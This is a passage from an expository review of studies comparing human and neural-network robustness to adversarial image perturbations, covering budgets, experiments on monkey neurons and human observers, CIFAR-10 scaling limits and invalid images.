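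Even at 2/255, people chose the copy perturbed toward "cat" 52% of the time, slightly but reliably more than chance. A network not used to compute the perturbations made the matching choice 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, people's choices were about five to seven percentage points above chance.

Robust accuracy depends on whether people still see an omelette, so a slight bias in choosing between two pictures of omelettes has little to do with it. When the researchers asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, people made relatively few errors even at 16/255, four times the ImageNet benchmark budget. This is good evidence for the premise that people are robust to perturbations of this kind.

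Researchers also disagree about whether people can guess a network's wrong answer to an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that they often can. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement with the network was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. Neither result bears much on robustness, because someone can guess that a network took a daisy for a jaguar while still seeing a daisy.

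### Perturbations computed on robust networks

Perhaps people resisted these perturbations only because standard networks are poor guides to human vision. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, built a better guide for part of a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferotemporal cortex and fitted an adversarially trained network to predict how strongly each site would respond to a picture. They then repeated three steps on each of six days:

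1. Use the fitted network to compute the perturbations that should change each site's response most.
2. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each and record the responses.
3. Retrain the network on those responses.

The attack improved as the network learned. On day 6, perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 1 changed the responses 2.7 times as much as on day 2.

Guo and colleagues compared neurons with networks by dividing the change in each neural site's response by how much that response normally varies from picture to picture. They did the same for units near the output of several networks. The neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. The neurons' true sensitivity could only be higher than measured, because the researchers attacked the neurons through an imperfect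 model and the network units directly.

The changes could be large. One site normally responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2.5 made it respond to a picture of a dog about as strongly as to the category it responded to most. Across sites, the average norm needed for such a change was about 4. People can barely see perturbations of norm 1. When Guo and colleagues asked people whether a clean picture and its perturbed copy were identical, they were right 51% of the time, and chance was 50%.

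Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why perception seems so stable when single neurons are this sensitive. People may be less robust than commonly assumed, or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining the responses of many neurons. A perturbation aimed at one site may leave most of the others still indicating a dog.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine categories such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". They computed the perturbations on four versions of one network, a standard one and three adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

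The perturbations from the standard network hardly affected people at ℓ2 budgets up to 30. With perturbations of budget 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a specific new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing times do not explain it.

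This counts against human robustness only if an ℓ2 budget of 30 is small. The table converts the budgets to one scale by spreading each ℓ2 change evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel picture.

| Perturbations | Budget | Change per colour value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet benchmark | ℓ∞ 4/255 | Up to 4 |
| Guo and colleagues, monkey neurons | ℓ2 1 to 10 | 0.7 to 6.6 |
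| Veerabadran and colleagues, unlimited viewing | ℓ∞ 2/255 to 16/255 | Up to 2 to 16 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 200 milliseconds | ℓ2 30 | 19.7 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, about 70 milliseconds | ℓ∞ 32/255 | Up to 32 |

Gaziv and colleagues call a norm of 30 low because random changes of that size do not affect people, and because two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. But Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of norm 19. An attacker with a budget of 30 can paint a new animal into the picture, and people who then name the new animal are not making a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending in a real picture of the new category, which had almost no effect at the same budgets. Their network was therefore very good at finding efficient changes, but that does not show which label is correct after the change.

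A perturbation within the ImageNet benchmark budget has an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.1. By Gaziv and colleagues' measure, the targeted effect on people first passed 10% at an ℓ2 budget of about 9. They did not test people on ℓ∞ perturbations, so their experiment does not show how robust people are at the benchmark budget. The most relevant evidence at that budget is still the few errors that Veerabadran and colleagues observed with perturbations from other networks.

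Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a robust network's. People may be more robust than that network, or the perturbations may just have been better suited to fooling the network, since the researchers had computed them on another network of the same design.

### The images that beat the best CIFAR-10 network

The clearest evidence at a benchmark perturbation budget comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated why no network had much more than 70% robust accuracy at 8/255. They first asked whether larger networks and more training images would be enough.

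To find out, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic images it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so the loss can never fall below E, which they estimated at 0.48. In their networks, robust accuracy was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 therefore corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

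Progress towards that limit would be extremely slow. Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network, which leads the RobustBench ranking. They estimate that reaching about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

The 90% is less certain than the fit makes it seem. A second formula fitted the results about equally well but gives an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%. Both formulas extrapolate a long way from results for one family of networks and one training method. The later transformer of Wu and colleagues belongs to a different family and was already slightly more robust. The formulas estimate where this training method would level off, and another method could have a different limit.

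Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the limit came from invalid images, which an attack has changed so much that their original labels no longer fit. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is still marked wrong.

To look for invalid images, the researchers took the 2,629 test images that their network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of them classified the perturbed versions at their own pace, rated their confidence in each answer as low or high, and later classified the clean versions. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, also classified the perturbed images.

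The three people were right on an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 perturbed images, or 64%. To turn this into a score for the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 images right, since the network had:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4 was right on 1,160 images, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

They counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object. Removing all 727 images from the test raises both scores:

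| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The researchers used the judges' answers to choose which images to remove. The rise in the network's score is therefore informative, but the rise in the human score is partly circular, as it is whenever people serve as their own reference classifier.

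The perturbations probably caused most of the human errors, since the average score was about 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. But the network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before the attack, so the set contains many unusually hard pictures. The researchers counted perturbed images as invalid without requiring that people recognise the clean versions, so some of the 727 invalid images may have been unrecognisable or mislabelled from the start.

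The striking agreement between 90.46% and the limit of the scaling formula may be a coincidence. The human figure depends on three people who all worked on the project. It also depends on their getting all 7,371 remaining images right, and Ho-Phuoc's students averaged only 93.9% on clean images. The 7,371 images are probably easier than average, but each 1% of errors on them would lower the human score by 0.74 points.

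The larger problem is that the attack targeted the network, and the worst perturbation for a person may be quite different. Different changes of the same size might make a person misread many of the 7,371 images that survived the attack on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not describe how people would perform under a direct attack.

The 90.46% is therefore an estimated upper bound for individuals like these three, although a poll of many people might score higher, as it does on clean images. It is 15 points above the best network's robust accuracy, which is also an upper bound but comes from an attack aimed at that network. Nobody has a useful lower bound for people, so these results are consistent with a person having 90% robust accuracy at this budget or less than the network's 75%.

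The figure could also fall as networks improve. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks affect people more, although their network trained at a budget of 10 was less effective against people than the one trained at 3. Bartoldson and colleagues' perturbations came from an unusually robust network, but an attack on a network with 85% robust accuracy might produce more deceptive images.

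### Classes as people see them

Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are at least 54 steps apart. But in nearly 300 cases, an attacker limited to eight steps turned a test picture into a deceptive image that most of the judges put in another class. As people see them, the classes are at most eight steps apart in these places. The separation theorem requires more than 16 steps for this budget, so its condition is not met there.

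The two findings are compatible. The deceptive images may never occur as photographs, so the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof could give each one its original label and count as perfectly robust. Its labels would then differ from people's on some of these images, as those of Tramèr and colleagues' certified network did on altered digits. People who cite separation to argue that a perfectly robust classifier exists are therefore not describing human vision.

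Invalid images may also explain a little of the accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used in training turned a picture of a horse into one that people might see as either a horse or a dog. Training then penalises the network for answering "dog". They have only preliminary evidence of this, and nobody has measured how much it reduces clean accuracy.

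Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports two more examples at 8/255. Fort attacked a classifier that combines predictions from all 54 layers of a network at several image resolutions. One perturbation changed its answer from "house" to "road" and another from "sea" to "mountain". At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience both perturbed pictures with a short list of possible answers, and most people gave the same wrong answers as the classifier.

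This was a demonstration with two selected pictures. The short list of answers may also have contributed to the result, since people could not give their own. Fort writes that successful attacks on this classifier affected human perception "not infrequently", but gives no rate. The examples still support Bartoldson and colleagues' finding, with a different kind of classifier and an audience outside the research team.

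### Robust networks as stand-ins for people

Nobody can attack a person directly, and attacking a robust network instead gives a good estimate for people only if the two classify images similarly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how far they agree in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and searched for pictures to which two of the networks gave different labels with high confidence.

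The pictures came from an image generator, not from perturbed photographs. A search over the generator's inputs produced 1,008 images that one network would call, for example, a lion and another a race car. Most look like odd but recognisable objects. Sixty people each saw 168 of the images, with no time limit, and chose between the two networks' answers, with ten people judging each image.

Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other nine people matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks stayed close to 50%.

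Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. But the design did not force all four to score about the same. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgments followed one of the networks, that network scored about 86%. None of the real networks came close, so none was a good model of people's judgments on these images.

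The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks, which made for a fairer comparison because these networks had not been used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks among the 17 did not agree with people noticeably more often.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which robust networks were used to find perturbations that work on people. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and Reznik and colleagues' images were not limited to that distance. A network may share enough features with people to be useful for finding changes that influence their answers, yet still distinguish lions from race cars differently than people do. Bartoldson and colleagues' results also show this partial overlap,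 since people correctly named about 64% of the images that had fooled the network.

Robust networks are therefore useful for finding perturbations that might change people's answers, provided that someone then shows the images to people. They are a poor substitute for human subjects, because a person may still see the original object in an image that fools the network, and an attack on the network can miss perturbations that would fool people.

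People may even have weaknesses that differ from one person to the next. Reznik and colleagues mention this possibility and note that it is hard to test, because an attacker would have to target one particular observer. Every human score so far comes from images aimed at something else. This matters because their own networks agreed with people much less often on images aimed at those networks than on images aimed at other networks.

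Guo and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give a much tighter bound on a person's robust accuracy, though still only an upper bound. Following their procedure for neurons, researchers would show a person perturbed pictures, fit a network to the answers, compute new perturbations on that network, and repeat until the attack stopped improving. By the last day, their model of the monkey's neurons had learned from about 100,000 samples. A person who gave one answer every two seconds would need about 56 hours to supply as many.
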